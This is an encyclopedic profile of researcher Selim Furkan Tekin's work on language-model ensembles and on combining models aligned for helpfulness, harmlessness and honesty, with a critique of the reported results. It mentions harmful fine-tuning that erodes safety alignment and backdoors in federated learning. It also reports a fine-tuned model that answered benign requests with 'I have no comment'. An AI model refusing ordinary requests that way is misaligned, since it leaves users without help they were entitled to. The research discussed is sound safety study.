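# Selim Furkan Tekin: research on language model ensembles and safety

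## Education, career and co-authors

Selim Furkan Tekin is a computer scientist who studies how to combine language models. Tekin has also worked with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) on keeping language models safe when someone trains them further. Tekin studied electrical engineering in Ankara, first researched weather and crime forecasting, and turned to language models after joining the research group of Ling Liu, a professor in Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science.

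A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, picks one, and repeats. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A firm that wants a model to answer its customers' questions will usually fine-tune a general one, which costs far less than building one from scratch. Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer acceptable ones. It is commonly done by fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning can weaken it. Several of Tekin's papers address this problem.

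An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called base models, into one answer. The simplest way to combine them is by vote. Voting helps only to the extent that the models fail on different questions, because models that all miss the same question cannot correct one another. Much of the work Tekin has led is about finding models whose errors differ.

### Bilkent and the forecasting papers

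Tekin wrote the master's thesis *Spatiotemporal series analysis and forecasting* (August 2022) in electrical and electronic engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara, with Suleyman Serdar Kozat as advisor. On a personal web page written during the master's program, Tekin lists a bachelor's degree from the same department, without a year, and a full-time job as a data scientist at Databoss. The page is undated, but its latest entries are from spring 2021. At least part of the master's research therefore overlapped with paid work.

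The earliest papers on *Selim F. Tekin*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, are two from a 2020 signal processing conference. In one, Tekin and Bilgin Aksoy forecast temperatures several steps ahead. In the other, Fatih Ilhan, Tekin and Aksoy forecast crime with convolutional neural networks, which scan a grid for local patterns. Tekin's personal page lists three more papers from the same year. One was about making classification and regression on time series interpretable, another was about deep learning on limited Turkish text, and the third, with Kozat among its authors, was about picking out names in Turkish social media posts. At that time Tekin was mainly interested in data that vary over both space and time, with language as a sideline.

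The weather work first appeared as a preprint in February 2021. The journal version, written with Kozat and Arda Fazla, another of Kozat's master's students, came out in *IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing* in 2024, and Fazla's *CV* links it to the 2021 preprint. Conventional forecasting solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, which takes a lot of computing, whereas Tekin's model learned from weather data. An encoder condenses a sequence of weather maps into an internal state, and a decoder turns that state into maps of the time steps ahead. The model's units carry memory from one step to the next and let each grid cell draw on its neighbours. An attention mechanism weights parts of the input by their relevance to the forecast. According to Tekin, the model beat the other deep learning models on large benchmark datasets and did about as well as the physical ones,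 so its main advantage over the physical models is that it needs less computing. The attention weights also followed patterns of atmospheric circulation, which suggests that the model had learned some real structure.

Crime posed a different difficulty. Earlier methods gave one probability to a large region, which hides the detail, as Tekin and Kozat (2021), in *Crime Prediction with Graph Neural Networks and Multivariate Normal Distributions*, object. Cutting the map into small cells brings the detail back but leaves most cells empty, with little for a model to learn from. Their solution has three steps:

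- An algorithm subdivides the map and turns the regions into the nodes of a graph.
- A recurrent network working on that graph encodes how the regions relate, giving each one a vector of numbers.
- The model converts those vectors into a multivariate Gaussian distribution, in effect a smooth surface of probability laid over the city.

The forecast is a smooth surface with a value at every point, so a user can read it at any resolution. Tekin describes this as a first in the literature and reports better scores than the leading models of the time on real and synthetic data. The preprint appeared in November 2021 and the journal version in 2023.

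### Georgia Tech

Tekin began publishing with Liu's group in 2023. Liu received her doctorate from Tilburg University in 1993, according to Georgia Tech's faculty page *Ling Liu*, and her interests range from distributed computing and data storage to trustworthy AI. She directs the Distributed Data Intensive Systems Lab and is a fellow of the engineering society IEEE, she writes in a biography on the university's site, *Prof. Dr. Ling Liu*. The group's papers reflect that background, covering both security and ways to run models efficiently across many machines.

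dblp lists three publications from Tekin's first year with the group, each with a different lead author. Ilhan led one on splitting a neural network between a device, a nearby server and the cloud. Sihao Hu led one on using LLMs to find security flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Tiansheng Huang led a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The danger there is that one participant plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Tekin's first paper as lead author in the group followed as a preprint in April 2024. It introduced FusionShot, a method for combining models that learn from only a few examples.

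Whether Tekin has completed the PhD is unconfirmed. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tekin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the RL-Focal system, still lists Tekin at Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science, with a university email address for correspondence. This affiliation is weak evidence either way, because authors often list the institution where they did the work even after leaving it. The university announced Ilhan's thesis defence for 13 November 2025, but no defence notice or dissertation has been found for Tekin.

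### Collaborators and funding

Ilhan is the longest-standing of the co-authors. Ilhan took bachelor's and master's degrees in Tekin's department at Bilkent, in 2019 and 2021, then a PhD under Liu, and is now a machine learning researcher at Apple. At Georgia Tech Ilhan led the papers on efficiency, and Tekin was a co-author of several. The notice Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Fatih ILHAN* outlines three of them:

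- **EENet** (2024) speeds up inference, the running of a trained model. It works on networks with several exits along their depth, and a scheduler decides which inputs can leave early with an answer, given the time available.
- **The transformer pruning method** (2024) reduces the graphics memory that fine-tuning needs. It cycles between cutting parts out of a large model, fine-tuning what remains and updating the whole, and it shares the work between the main processor and the graphics processor.
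- **FedHFT** (2025) fine-tunes a model across many clients whose private data stay where they are. It groups the clients into clusters and trains a mixture of adapters, small add-on modules, to suit differences in their data and hardware.

Huang leads the safety papers. They include Lisa and Booster, two defences against harmful fine-tuning; a survey of that field; and *Safety Tax*, on how safety alignment reduces a model's reasoning ability. Hu co-authored most of the papers the group has published with Tekin and led a 2024 survey of LLM-based game-playing agents.

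Zachary Yahn led a 2025 paper on attacks that alter images to disrupt the attention mechanism of transformer-based object detectors. Yahn and Yichang Xu both worked on H3Fusion, Tekin's method for combining models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. Xu is also second author of *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Tekin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents V3Fusion, a system for ensembles of models that take images as well as text. Margaret Loper, also of Georgia Tech, co-authored the FusionShot, V3Fusion and object detector papers.

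Gaowen Liu and Ramana Kompella, who work at the network equipment company Cisco, are co-authors of EENet, FedHFT, RL-Focal, V3Fusion and the survey of game-playing agents. The RL-Focal acknowledgements list three grants from the US National Science Foundation, one from Cisco's Edge AI program, and Georgia Tech's shared computing service, PACE. The V3Fusion acknowledgements list two of the same National Science Foundation grants, the Cisco grant and PACE, along with an IBM faculty award and a GTRI PhD Fellowship whose holder is not named. Both papers use openly available base models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so Cisco had no model of its own in the comparisons.

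### The main papers

The page *Selim F. Tekin* on the bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 25 papers from 2020 to 2025. The number of separate works is slightly lower, because FusionShot, Lisa and the weather model each appear twice, as a preprint and as a published paper. The table gives the main papers from 2024 on, by publication year. The author orders come mostly from the publication list that Ilhan keeps.

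| Paper | Year and venue | Subject | Tekin's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Preprint 2021; IEEE TGRS 2024 | Forecasts learned from weather data | First of three |
| EENet | WACV 2024 | Faster inference through early exits | Fifth of twelve |
| Transformer pruning | CVPR 2024 | Fine-tuning with less memory | Third of six |
| LLM-TOPLA | EMNLP Findings 2024 | Choosing and combining LLMs | First of five |
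| Lisa | NeurIPS 2024 | Defence against harmful fine-tuning | Fourth of five |
| Survey of harmful fine-tuning | Preprint 2024 | Attacks and defences | Co-author |
| Booster | ICLR 2025 | Defence against harmful fine-tuning | Fourth of five |
| *Safety Tax* | Preprint 2025 | Cost of safety alignment to reasoning | Co-author |
| FusionShot | Preprint 2024; ACM TIST 2025 | Ensembles that learn from few examples | First of six |
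| Attacks on object detectors | ICCV 2025 | Disrupting attention in vision models | Second of eight |
| FedHFT | IEEE CogMI 2025 | Fine-tuning across many clients | Second of nine |
| H3Fusion | Preprint 2024; EACL 2026 | Combining aligned models | First of seven |
| RL-Focal | Preprint 2025; ICML 2026 | Choosing LLMs by reinforcement learning | First of four |
| V3Fusion | Preprint 2026 | Ensembles of vision-language models | First of six |

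In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher. Liu is last on all the Georgia Tech papers whose author order is known. By this convention, the ensemble papers are Tekin's own line of research, while the defences against harmful fine-tuning are Huang's, with Tekin in a supporting role.

The delay between preprint and publication affects how to read the results. RL-Focal appeared at a conference in 2026, but the strongest base models in its tests, such as Qwen-2.5-72b, date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. H3Fusion was published after a delay of about the same length.

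Tekin seems to have given no interviews and written no essays or forum posts about this work. The impact statement in the RL-Focal paper, where authors can discuss consequences for society, is the conference's stock wording to the effect that nothing needs special mention. The record of Tekin's views on AI safety therefore comes from papers with several authors, and the opinions in them are joint.

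## Focal diversity and the choice of models to combine

Suppose three models each answer 80% of a test's questions correctly. If they all fail on the same questions, a majority vote also scores 80%, so the two extra models don't improve accuracy. If no two of them ever fail on the same question, the vote is right every time. Real models fall between these extremes.

In the RL-Focal paper, Tekin and colleagues start from a standard result about averages. When N models each predict a number and the ensemble takes the mean, its expected squared error, leaving aside noise in the data, is

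bias² + variance / N + (1 − 1/N) × covariance

Bias is the members' average systematic error. Variance measures how much a typical member's predictions scatter, and covariance measures how much two members' predictions deviate together. Going from two models to ten cuts the weight on variance from a half to a tenth but raises the weight on covariance from a half to nine tenths. So adding more models eventually helps little unless their errors differ. The formula applies to the squared error of averaged numbers, so it is only an analogy for a vote between options A and D.

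A pool of N models contains 2^N − N − 1 possible teams of two or more. Ensemble pruning, which means choosing a small subset of the pool, requires a way to rank these teams.

### The score and a worked example

Focal diversity needs only a record of which model got which question wrong. The calculation has three steps:

1. Pick one member, the focal model, and keep only the questions it failed.
2. On those questions, work out P(1), the chance that one randomly chosen member failed, and P(2), the chance that two randomly chosen members both failed. The focal model's score is 1 − P(2)/P(1).
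3. Do the same with every other member as the focal model, and average the scores.

Take a team of three whose focal model failed 10 questions.

| Who failed | Questions | Chance that one random member failed | Chance that two random members failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The focal model alone | 6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The focal model and one other | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P(1) is (6 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 10 = 0.5, and P(2) is (3 × 1/3 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If the other two members scored 0.5 and 0.4, the team's focal diversity would be 0.5. Focal diversity ranges from 0, when members always fail together, to 1, when they never do.

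The score does not measure how often the models fail. A focal model with 100 failures, split 60, 30 and 10, would also get 0.6. Ranking by focal diversity alone can therefore favour weak models that fail on different inputs.

Tekin and colleagues take the ratio from a 1997 paper by Partridge and Krzanowski on diversity in software. *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023), a study of image classifiers, went through the members one at a time before Tekin's papers did. In that study, this step picked better teams of four than the ratio alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the three top-ranked teams all beat the full ensemble's accuracy of 96.33%.

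The RL-Focal paper also gives two proofs, but they add little support for the measure. The first shows that averaging the models' outputs gives a system at least as robust to small disturbances as its least robust member, which is true whether or not the ensemble is diverse. The second, meant to show that high focal diversity pushes the covariance between members down towards −1, is flawed because it covers only questions that the focal model failed. The focal model's failure is constant on those questions, so its covariance with any other model's failures is zero. Over all questions, two models that never fail together do have negative covariance, so the intuition behind the proof is sound.

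### FusionShot and LLM-TOPLA

Tekin first applied the measure to few-shot classifiers, which learn to recognise a new category from a handful of example images. Researchers test these models on episodes, which are small tasks, each with its own categories and examples. *Robust Few-Shot Ensemble Learning with Focal Diversity-Based Pruning* (2024), the FusionShot paper, computes focal diversity from failed episodes and ranks teams by a weighted sum of diversity and accuracy on validation data. The accuracy term compensates for the limitation described above, but the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, a team with 70% accuracy and a diversity of 0.6 ties with a team with 80% accuracy and a diversity of 0.5.

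Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *LLM-TOPLA*. They collected the outputs of eight LLMs on four benchmarks. Eight models can form 247 teams, and the pruning step recommends a few of the best.

The system then combines the members' answers in one of two ways. For multiple-choice questions, a small neural network takes the probability that each member gives to each option and produces a new set of probabilities. It is trained on questions with known answers, so it can learn which members are reliable and sometimes choose an option that most of them rejected. Maths problems have no options, so Tekin and colleagues ran each model ten times and used the share of runs that gave each answer as that answer's probability. For open-ended questions, a larger network with 161 million parameters reads the question and all the members' answers, then writes its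 own answer.

In 2024 LLM-TOPLA beat Mixtral by 2.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel sub-networks and a router that sets how much each contributes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLM-TOPLA beat the best rival ensemble by 2.1%. The models are now long out of date, but one comparison is still instructive. According to the RL-Focal paper, LLM-TOPLA scored 72.77% on MMLU with three of the eight models, while a majority vote of all eight scored 68.06%, below Mixtral's 70.53% on its own.

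The gains on open-ended tasks were much larger. The F1 score on the question-answering set SearchQA was 3.9 times that of the best single models, and ROUGE-1 on the summarisation set XSum rose by more than 38 points. Both measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. A network trained on a dataset's own reference answers learns their length and style as well as their content, which could account for a good part of the difference.

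### V3Fusion: comparing how models encode images

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language part, which reasons from them. Two models can fail on different questions because they encode the picture or reason about it differently. Tekin and colleagues measure both kinds of difference in V3Fusion, a March 2026 preprint.

Encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so the vectors can't be compared directly. Tekin and colleagues compare which pictures each encoder represents as similar. For each encoder, they tabulate the similarity between every pair of pictures, then use an existing method, centred kernel alignment, to measure how closely two encoders' tables agree. They restrict the comparison to questions the focal model got wrong, average over the team, and subtract the result from 1 to get a second diversity score.

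With 20 models in the pool there are 1,048,555 possible teams. Scoring every one took 16,202 seconds, about four and a half hours. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best teams found so far, took 55 seconds, though it is not guaranteed to find the best team. It was about 295 times faster, well short of the five orders of magnitude that the paper states. It is also unclear what the search maximised, because the main text and the appendix differ. The main text gives the average of the two diversity scores. The appendix gives half the weight to focal diversity, a quarter to a standard measure of agreement and a quarter to voting accuracy. Only the appendix version depends on how good the models are.

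The experiments used a pool of six models. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, accuracy rose from 51.55% for the best single model to 56.09%, a relative gain of 8.8% (the paper prints 8.09%). On the harder MMMU-Pro, it rose from 46.98% to 49.27%, a relative gain of 4.9%. In the final system, V3Fusion discards the fused answer if it is too uncertain compared with the members' uncertainty, and averages the base models' probabilities instead.

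Tekin and colleagues also tested the stages separately. Choosing a team by diversity and then taking a vote gained 1.4 points over the best single model on MMMU but lost 1.8 on MMMU-Pro. Running all six models through the trained fusion network, with no pruning, gained 3.4 points on MMMU and 0.55 on MMMU-Pro. The trained network therefore helped more than the choice of team on these two benchmarks, but the choice of team helped more on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that call for everyday knowledge. A comparison with five other measures of disagreement provides better evidence for focal diversity. The teams chosen by focal diversity reached 54.5% on MMMU, compared with 50.3% for the best of the alternatives.

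The V3Fusion results also give some support to the suspicion about reference answers. On OCR-VQA, which asks about the text on book covers, Tekin and colleagues fine-tuned one of the base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to combine the pool's answers. Its F1 score was 87.0, against 88.8 for V3Fusion, and its answers were slightly more likely to match the reference exactly. Much of the advantage on open-ended tasks seems available to any model trained on the same answers.

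### RL-Focal: choosing the team as questions arrive

A fixed team of models suits the kind of question its designers tested it on, whereas RL-Focal changes the team as questions come in. Its two small networks, the Decider agent and the Fusion agent, learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that bring higher rewards.

The Decider's input is a list of the models now in the team, the size of the team, and diversity scores calculated over recent questions, 500 in the main experiments. For each model in the pool it outputs a probability, and a random draw at that probability decides whether the model joins the next team. (Tekin and colleagues also had it choose among models fine-tuned to be helpful, safe or truthful.)

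The Decider's input does not include the text of the question, so it can adapt to a run of similar questions but can't distinguish a single chemistry question from a history question. Tekin and colleagues assume that questions on the same topic usually follow one another, so they kept the benchmark questions in their original order. They report no test on shuffled questions, where the Decider would have much less useful information.

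The Fusion agent receives the probabilities that the chosen models give to each option, along with recent rewards, and picks the final answer. In one murder mystery with two suspects, three models all favoured the wrong one, with probabilities of 50%, 98% and 61%, but the Fusion agent chose the right one. The story was not part of its input, so it must have relied on a statistical pattern in how those models err, which may or may not hold on other kinds of question.

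Both agents receive a reward of 1 when the final answer is correct. When it is wrong, the Decider loses 1 plus 0.1 times the share of the pool it used. With 14 models in the pool, the Decider loses 1.05 for a wrong answer from a team of seven and 1.1 for one from all 14. The penalty for team size is mild and applies only to wrong answers, so the reward for a correct answer is the same whether the team has one model or 14.

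Training both agents from scratch is unstable because each depends on what the other does. Tekin and colleagues give them a warm start on questions with known answers. In the first half of this training, only the Decider learns, and a simple vote stands in for the Fusion agent. In the second half, only the Fusion agent learns, using the teams the Decider picks. Without the warm start, accuracy was 2–3% lower. A third network takes as input the information available to both agents and estimates how promising the situation is, which makes their updates more stable. Both agents keep updating at regular intervals while in use.

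### Benchmark results and costs

RL-Focal beat the best model in its pool on all five benchmarks. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, MUSR tests reasoning over long stories, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The oracle column gives the score of a hypothetical system that is right whenever at least one model in the pool is right.

| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Best single model (%) | RL-Focal (%) | Relative gain (%) | Oracle (%) |
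|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12 | 82.68 | 83.59 | 1.10 | 95.73 |
| GSM8K | 9 | 91.99 | 93.89 | 2.07 | 96.06 |
| BBH | 14 | 59.94 | 65.00 | 8.48 | 80.25 |
| MUSR | 14 | 53.95 | 55.25 | 2.40 | 78.26 |
| GPQA | 14 | 45.56 | 48.28 | 5.97 | 79.01 |

The 8.48% in the abstract is the relative gain on BBH, the largest of the five gains, and comes to about 5 points. Tekin and colleagues describe a pool of 14 models, but they left some of these out and took their MMLU or GSM8K scores from technical reports.

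The gain on MMLU is 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.7 over five runs, so it could be chance. The gain on GPQA is 2.7 points, well above its standard error of 0.6, but that standard error only covers variation between runs on the same questions. Eleven of the 14 single-model scores on GPQA are exact multiples of 1/90, so the test set probably had 90 questions, which would make the gain two or three questions.

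The comparison with RLAE, a rival method that also uses reinforcement learning, is fairer than most because both systems had the same three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. RL-Focal scored 69.2% on MMLU and 36.8% on GPQA, compared with 69.1% and 35.3% for RLAE. More importantly, RL-Focal uses less computation because it runs only the models it selects, while RLAE runs every model on every question.

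Tekin and colleagues report savings of 2 and 9 times, and elsewhere 8 times. Their cost figures give 2.3 times on MMLU (8,486 cents against 19,656) and 6.6 times on GPQA (274 against 1,810). The MMLU ratio is doubtful because RLAE's cost there equals the sum of only two models' costs. It should include all three, as it does on GPQA, which would raise the ratio to 2.8.

Another alternative to RL-Focal, besides RLAE, is to run only the best of the three models. On MMLU, Qwen-2.5-7B alone scored 68.2% for 3,931 cents, while RL-Focal scored one point higher but cost more than twice as much. On GPQA, RL-Focal was slightly cheaper and slightly more accurate than Qwen-2.5-7B.

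### How far the claims hold

RL-Focal is still well short of the oracle. It closes about 5% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on MUSR, 7% on MMLU, 8% on GPQA, 25% on BBH and 47% on GSM8K. However, the oracle's score is partly luck. If 14 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98% of the time, but no system could tell which. The real room for improvement is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

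A more practical limit is that RL-Focal needs to be given the correct answer soon after it gives its own. To show that it adapts, Tekin and colleagues ran 5,387 questions from different benchmarks one after another and compared it with a fusion network trained only on BBH. RL-Focal did better throughout, but it kept receiving the correct answers while the other network stayed frozen. A user who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so a deployed system would need some other signal.

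In *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning*, Tekin and Liu (2026) name RL-Focal's need for labelled warm-start data as a drawback and present VL-Scout, a successor for vision-language models that can start without such data. Its router uses the question and the image to choose a model. A fusion model then reads the chosen model's reasoning and either answers or requests another model, up to three in total. Without prior training data, VL-Scout reached 60.4% on MMMU, against 57.8% for the best of its 11 base models, but its lead on MMMU-Pro was only 0.2 points. It still needs feedback because it learns from rewards for correct answers.

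The age of RL-Focal's base models also matters, because newer single models have outperformed the whole ensemble. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-plus alone correctly answered 85.4% of a sample from MMLU-Pro. RL-Focal scored 83.6% on MMLU, the easier original benchmark. It is unknown whether RL-Focal would improve on a pool of these newer models.

Kim mainly examines whether five diversity scores, including focal diversity, predict how much a team gains from voting. Kim formed every possible team of two to four from 30 LLMs and compared each team's majority vote with its best member. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the 4,060 teams of three. Focal diversity had a correlation of −0.54 with the gain from voting, so more diverse teams tended to do worse. Much of this is because diversity scores partly reflect ability, and weaker members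 can lower the vote's accuracy to their own level even when one member is strong. When Kim controlled for the best and the average accuracy in each team, the correlation was +0.05, and for teams of four it was −0.14.

Shared errors may still be harmful. The measure that held up best in Kim's tests was how often pairs of members fail on the same question. Its correlation with the gain was −0.43 after the same controls, though the correlation was weaker on hard questions and in some pools.

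Kim looked only at voting, whereas Tekin's systems mostly rely on trained fusion, so the audit does not refute their benchmark results. It does undermine the usual explanation for them. Tekin and colleagues plot the accuracy of many teams against focal diversity and find that the two rise together, but they do not control for the members' ability. The stage-by-stage results from V3Fusion are fairly consistent with Kim's findings, since voting with a diverse team was not reliably better than using one good model. In VL-Scout's tests, too, a vote among the router's top three models scored slightly below the best single model on both MMMU and MMMU-Pro.

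Another paper, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), suggests a better way to choose an ensemble within a budget. It looks for the set of models whose predictions together carry the most information about the right answer. A strong model that repeats what the others provide adds little, and so does a weak model whose errors are merely unusual. This single measure accounts for both accuracy and overlap, with no weights to set. The paper also derives a lower bound on the error of an ensemble whose members make correlated mistakes, which would explain why adding models soon stops helping.

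Tekin's own work has moved in a similar direction. VL-Scout's router keeps a running count of which models have answered correctly in each category of question. It does not use focal diversity as an input, and the measure appears only as an axis on a plot of the possible teams. In that plot the router settles on a strong pair of models, but Tekin and Liu had set it to favour those two at the start.

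## Combining models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest

The ensembles described so far combine models to get more answers right. Tekin has also combined models to change how they behave. Developers commonly want a language model to be helpful, harmless and honest, but fine-tuning for one of these aims can weaken another. Strict safety training can make a model refuse reasonable requests, while permissive training can make it answer dangerous ones, as Liang, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. Training for harmlessness can also make answers less honest, according to Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*

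The aims do not always conflict. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes fine-tuning a model to be more honest about questions it cannot answer. GPT-4o rated 666 of the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts as safe before this training and 662 or 669 afterwards, depending on the method. It rated none as unsafe. That model was already safe, whereas Tekin's experiments start from one with no safety alignment.

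In *H3Fusion*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one model each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and join the three into a mixture of experts. They first released the work as a preprint of the same name in 2024. The published version describes alignment as a controlled drift in the model's internal representations. It also adds a training objective based on the distance between the embeddings (vectors representing text) of generated and desired answers, and a comparison with model merging. Two of its three headline figures match the preprint's, so the main experiments have probably not changed. The measures, formulas and scores below come from the preprint.

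### How the three aims become scores

| Aim | Training data | Test | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 20,000 instructions with answers (Alpaca) | 805 new instructions (AlpacaEval) | GPT-4o | Win rate: how often the judge prefers the answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model |
| Harmless | The safe answers among 27,186 question-and-answer pairs (BeaverTails) | 1,000 harmful questions from the same dataset | The classifier beaver-dam-7b | Harmful score: the share of answers that the classifier flags as unsafe |
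| Honest | 1,425 examples from half of TruthfulQA | The other 409 questions | Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models | Share of truthful answers × share of informative answers |

The win rate measures which of two answers looks better, not whether the answer solved the user's problem. Automated judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and the code repository, git-disl's *H3 Fusion*, uses the first version of AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length.

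The harmful score comes from a classifier that takes only the answer as input and checks it against 14 categories of harm. A refusal, an irrelevant reply and a careful explanation of the risks all count as equally safe.

TruthfulQA, the test for honesty, is the furthest from the everyday meaning of its label. It tests whether a model answers correctly when a question invites a common misconception, but a person who repeats a myth in good faith is mistaken rather than dishonest. Tekin and colleagues describe the score as the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative, but multiplying the truthful share by the informative share doesn't necessarily give that percentage. If 60% of answers are truthful and 60% are informative, the product is 36%, while the share that are both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

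The overall score is the win rate plus the truthfulness score minus the harmful score, divided by three, so its maximum is 66.7. This equal weighting is a strong value judgement, because one extra point of win rate offsets one extra point of harmful answers.

### Building the combined model

Tekin and colleagues start with three copies of Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and fine-tune one to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be honest. Every layer of the model has an attention part, which relates the words to one another, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each word's vector separately. They train only the feed-forward parts. Compared with training all the weights, this raised the helpful model's win rate from 66.52% to 72.00% and lowered the harmless and honest models' scores on their own aims by less than a point each.

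Because the three copies now differ only in their feed-forward parts, they are easy to join. Each layer of the combined model has one shared attention part and three feed-forward experts. A small router gives each expert a score for the incoming vector h, keeps the two highest and converts them into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is

G₁ × FFN₁(h) + G₂ × FFN₂(h) + G₃ × FFN₃(h)

where FFNᵢ is expert i and Gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for the expert left out. The combined model has 15.4 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion of them on each word. Running all three models separately would use about 20 billion, and running one would use 6.7 billion. In practice, an answer took 3.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 for a single model, because the code ran the experts one after another.

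The router and experts then train together on a mixture of the three datasets. The training minimises

L_CE + λL_G + L_R

L_CE is the usual loss for a language model, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the next word fragment of the desired answer. L_G is the gating loss, and λ sets how much it counts:

L_G = −(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ tᵢ log(qᵢⱼ)

N is the number of layers. tᵢ is 1 if the prompt comes from expert i's dataset and 0 otherwise, and qᵢⱼ is the weight that the router in layer j gives to expert i before it drops the lowest. For a harmful prompt, the gating loss is 0.11 if every router gives the safety expert a weight of 0.9, and 1.61 if every router gives it 0.2. Training therefore pushes the routers to give more weight to the matching expert.

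This worked for helpfulness and safety, with instructions going mostly to the helpful expert and harmful prompts to the safety expert. But TruthfulQA questions went to those same two experts instead of the truthful one, so the combined model's truthfulness can't come mainly from the expert trained for it.

L_R is the regularization term:

L_R = Σᵢ γᵢ (‖Wᵢ,up‖ + ‖Wᵢ,down‖ + ‖Wᵢ,gate‖)

The three W's are the weight matrices inside expert i, ‖W‖ measures the overall size of a matrix's entries, and γᵢ sets the strength of the penalty for that expert. The penalty is meant to control how far the experts drift during training, but as written it penalises large weights, so it pulls each expert's weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. Penalising the difference between an expert's current and original weights would limit drift directly.

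Tekin and colleagues found that a larger γ made the experts drift further, which fits this reading. When asked how it would kill someone, the model answered that it would never do so if the penalty on the safety expert was light (0.0001), but described its approach if the penalty was heavy (0.1). The term is better understood as an adjustable way to weaken a chosen expert, and the researchers used it that way, penalising only the safety expert to recover some helpfulness.

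### Results and the headline gains

Tekin and colleagues also built two more familiar ensembles from the same three models. In the instruct ensemble, another fine-tuned Llama-2 reads the three answers and writes a final one. In the summary ensemble, a much smaller network taken from LLM-TOPLA does this instead.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Harmful score (%) | Truthful × informative (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
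| Llama-2 7B before alignment | 13.79 | 42.00 | 18.82 | −3.13 |
| Helpful model | 66.52 | 46.00 | 26.89 | 15.80 |
| Safe model | 59.86 | 33.00 | 32.03 | 19.63 |
| Truthful model | 6.80 | 3.20 | 41.10 | 14.90 |
| Summary ensemble | 12.00 | 10.20 | 30.91 | 10.90 |
| Instruct ensemble | 44.00 | 26.40 | 31.08 | 16.23 |
| H3Fusion, best settings | 80.00 | 28.80 | 41.73 | 30.98 |
| One model trained on all three datasets | 72.00 | 31.60 | 42.79 | 27.73 |
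| H3Fusion without the extra losses | 72.00 | 30.40 | 39.85 | 27.15 |
| H3Fusion with gating loss | 70.00 | 27.60 | 43.28 | 28.56 |
| H3Fusion with gating loss and regularization | 74.00 | 29.00 | 42.05 | 29.02 |

The averages in the last four rows follow the formula. The preprint prints slightly lower ones (27.42, 26.7, 27.93 and 28.43), which don't.

The published abstract gives gains for H3Fusion of 11.37% over each individually aligned model, 13.77% over other ensembles and 6.18% over model merging. The first figure nearly matches the 11.35-point gap between the average scores of H3Fusion (30.98) and the safe model (19.63). It is therefore a difference in points on the combined average, and only over the best of the three models. H3Fusion does not beat each model on every aim, since its harmful score is nine times the truthful model's.

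The other two gains are harder to trace. No comparison in the preprint's tables gives 13.77. H3Fusion leads the instruct ensemble by 14.75 points and the summary ensemble by 20.08. The 6.18% gain is new in the published version. Both gains are presumably differences in the same average.

A single model trained on all three datasets is harder to beat than the single-aim models, though it has less than half as many parameters as H3Fusion. With other settings equal, H3Fusion did slightly worse than this model without its extra losses and 1.3 points better with both. Further tuning raised the lead to 3.3 points. Most of the improvement over the single-aim models therefore seems to come from training on all the data, and the experts add a little more.

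Even that small lead is uncertain. Tekin and colleagues say their tables use all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, but a win rate of 72.00% is impossible with that number. All the fused models have whole-number win rates, which suggests the test used 100 instructions, as the preprint's plots did. With 100 instructions, a win rate near 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the differences between 70%, 72% and 74% could easily be chance. The plots comparing different settings also used test questions, so the best settings may partly suit that test.

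### A safe model that is no use

Only 3.2% of the truthful model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, but it won just 6.8% of comparisons on helpfulness. When a user asked for help with nicer handwriting, it replied, "I have no comment." It gave the same reply to a question about frightening a pet dog. Many of TruthfulQA's reference answers include this phrase, so the model probably learned it there and used it on other kinds of questions.

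In the RL-Focal paper, Tekin and colleagues fine-tuned three more Llama-2-7b models, and an agent called the Decider had to pick one of them for each query.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Harmful score (%) | Truthfulness (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before alignment | 13.79 | 42.00 | 21.03 | −2.39 |
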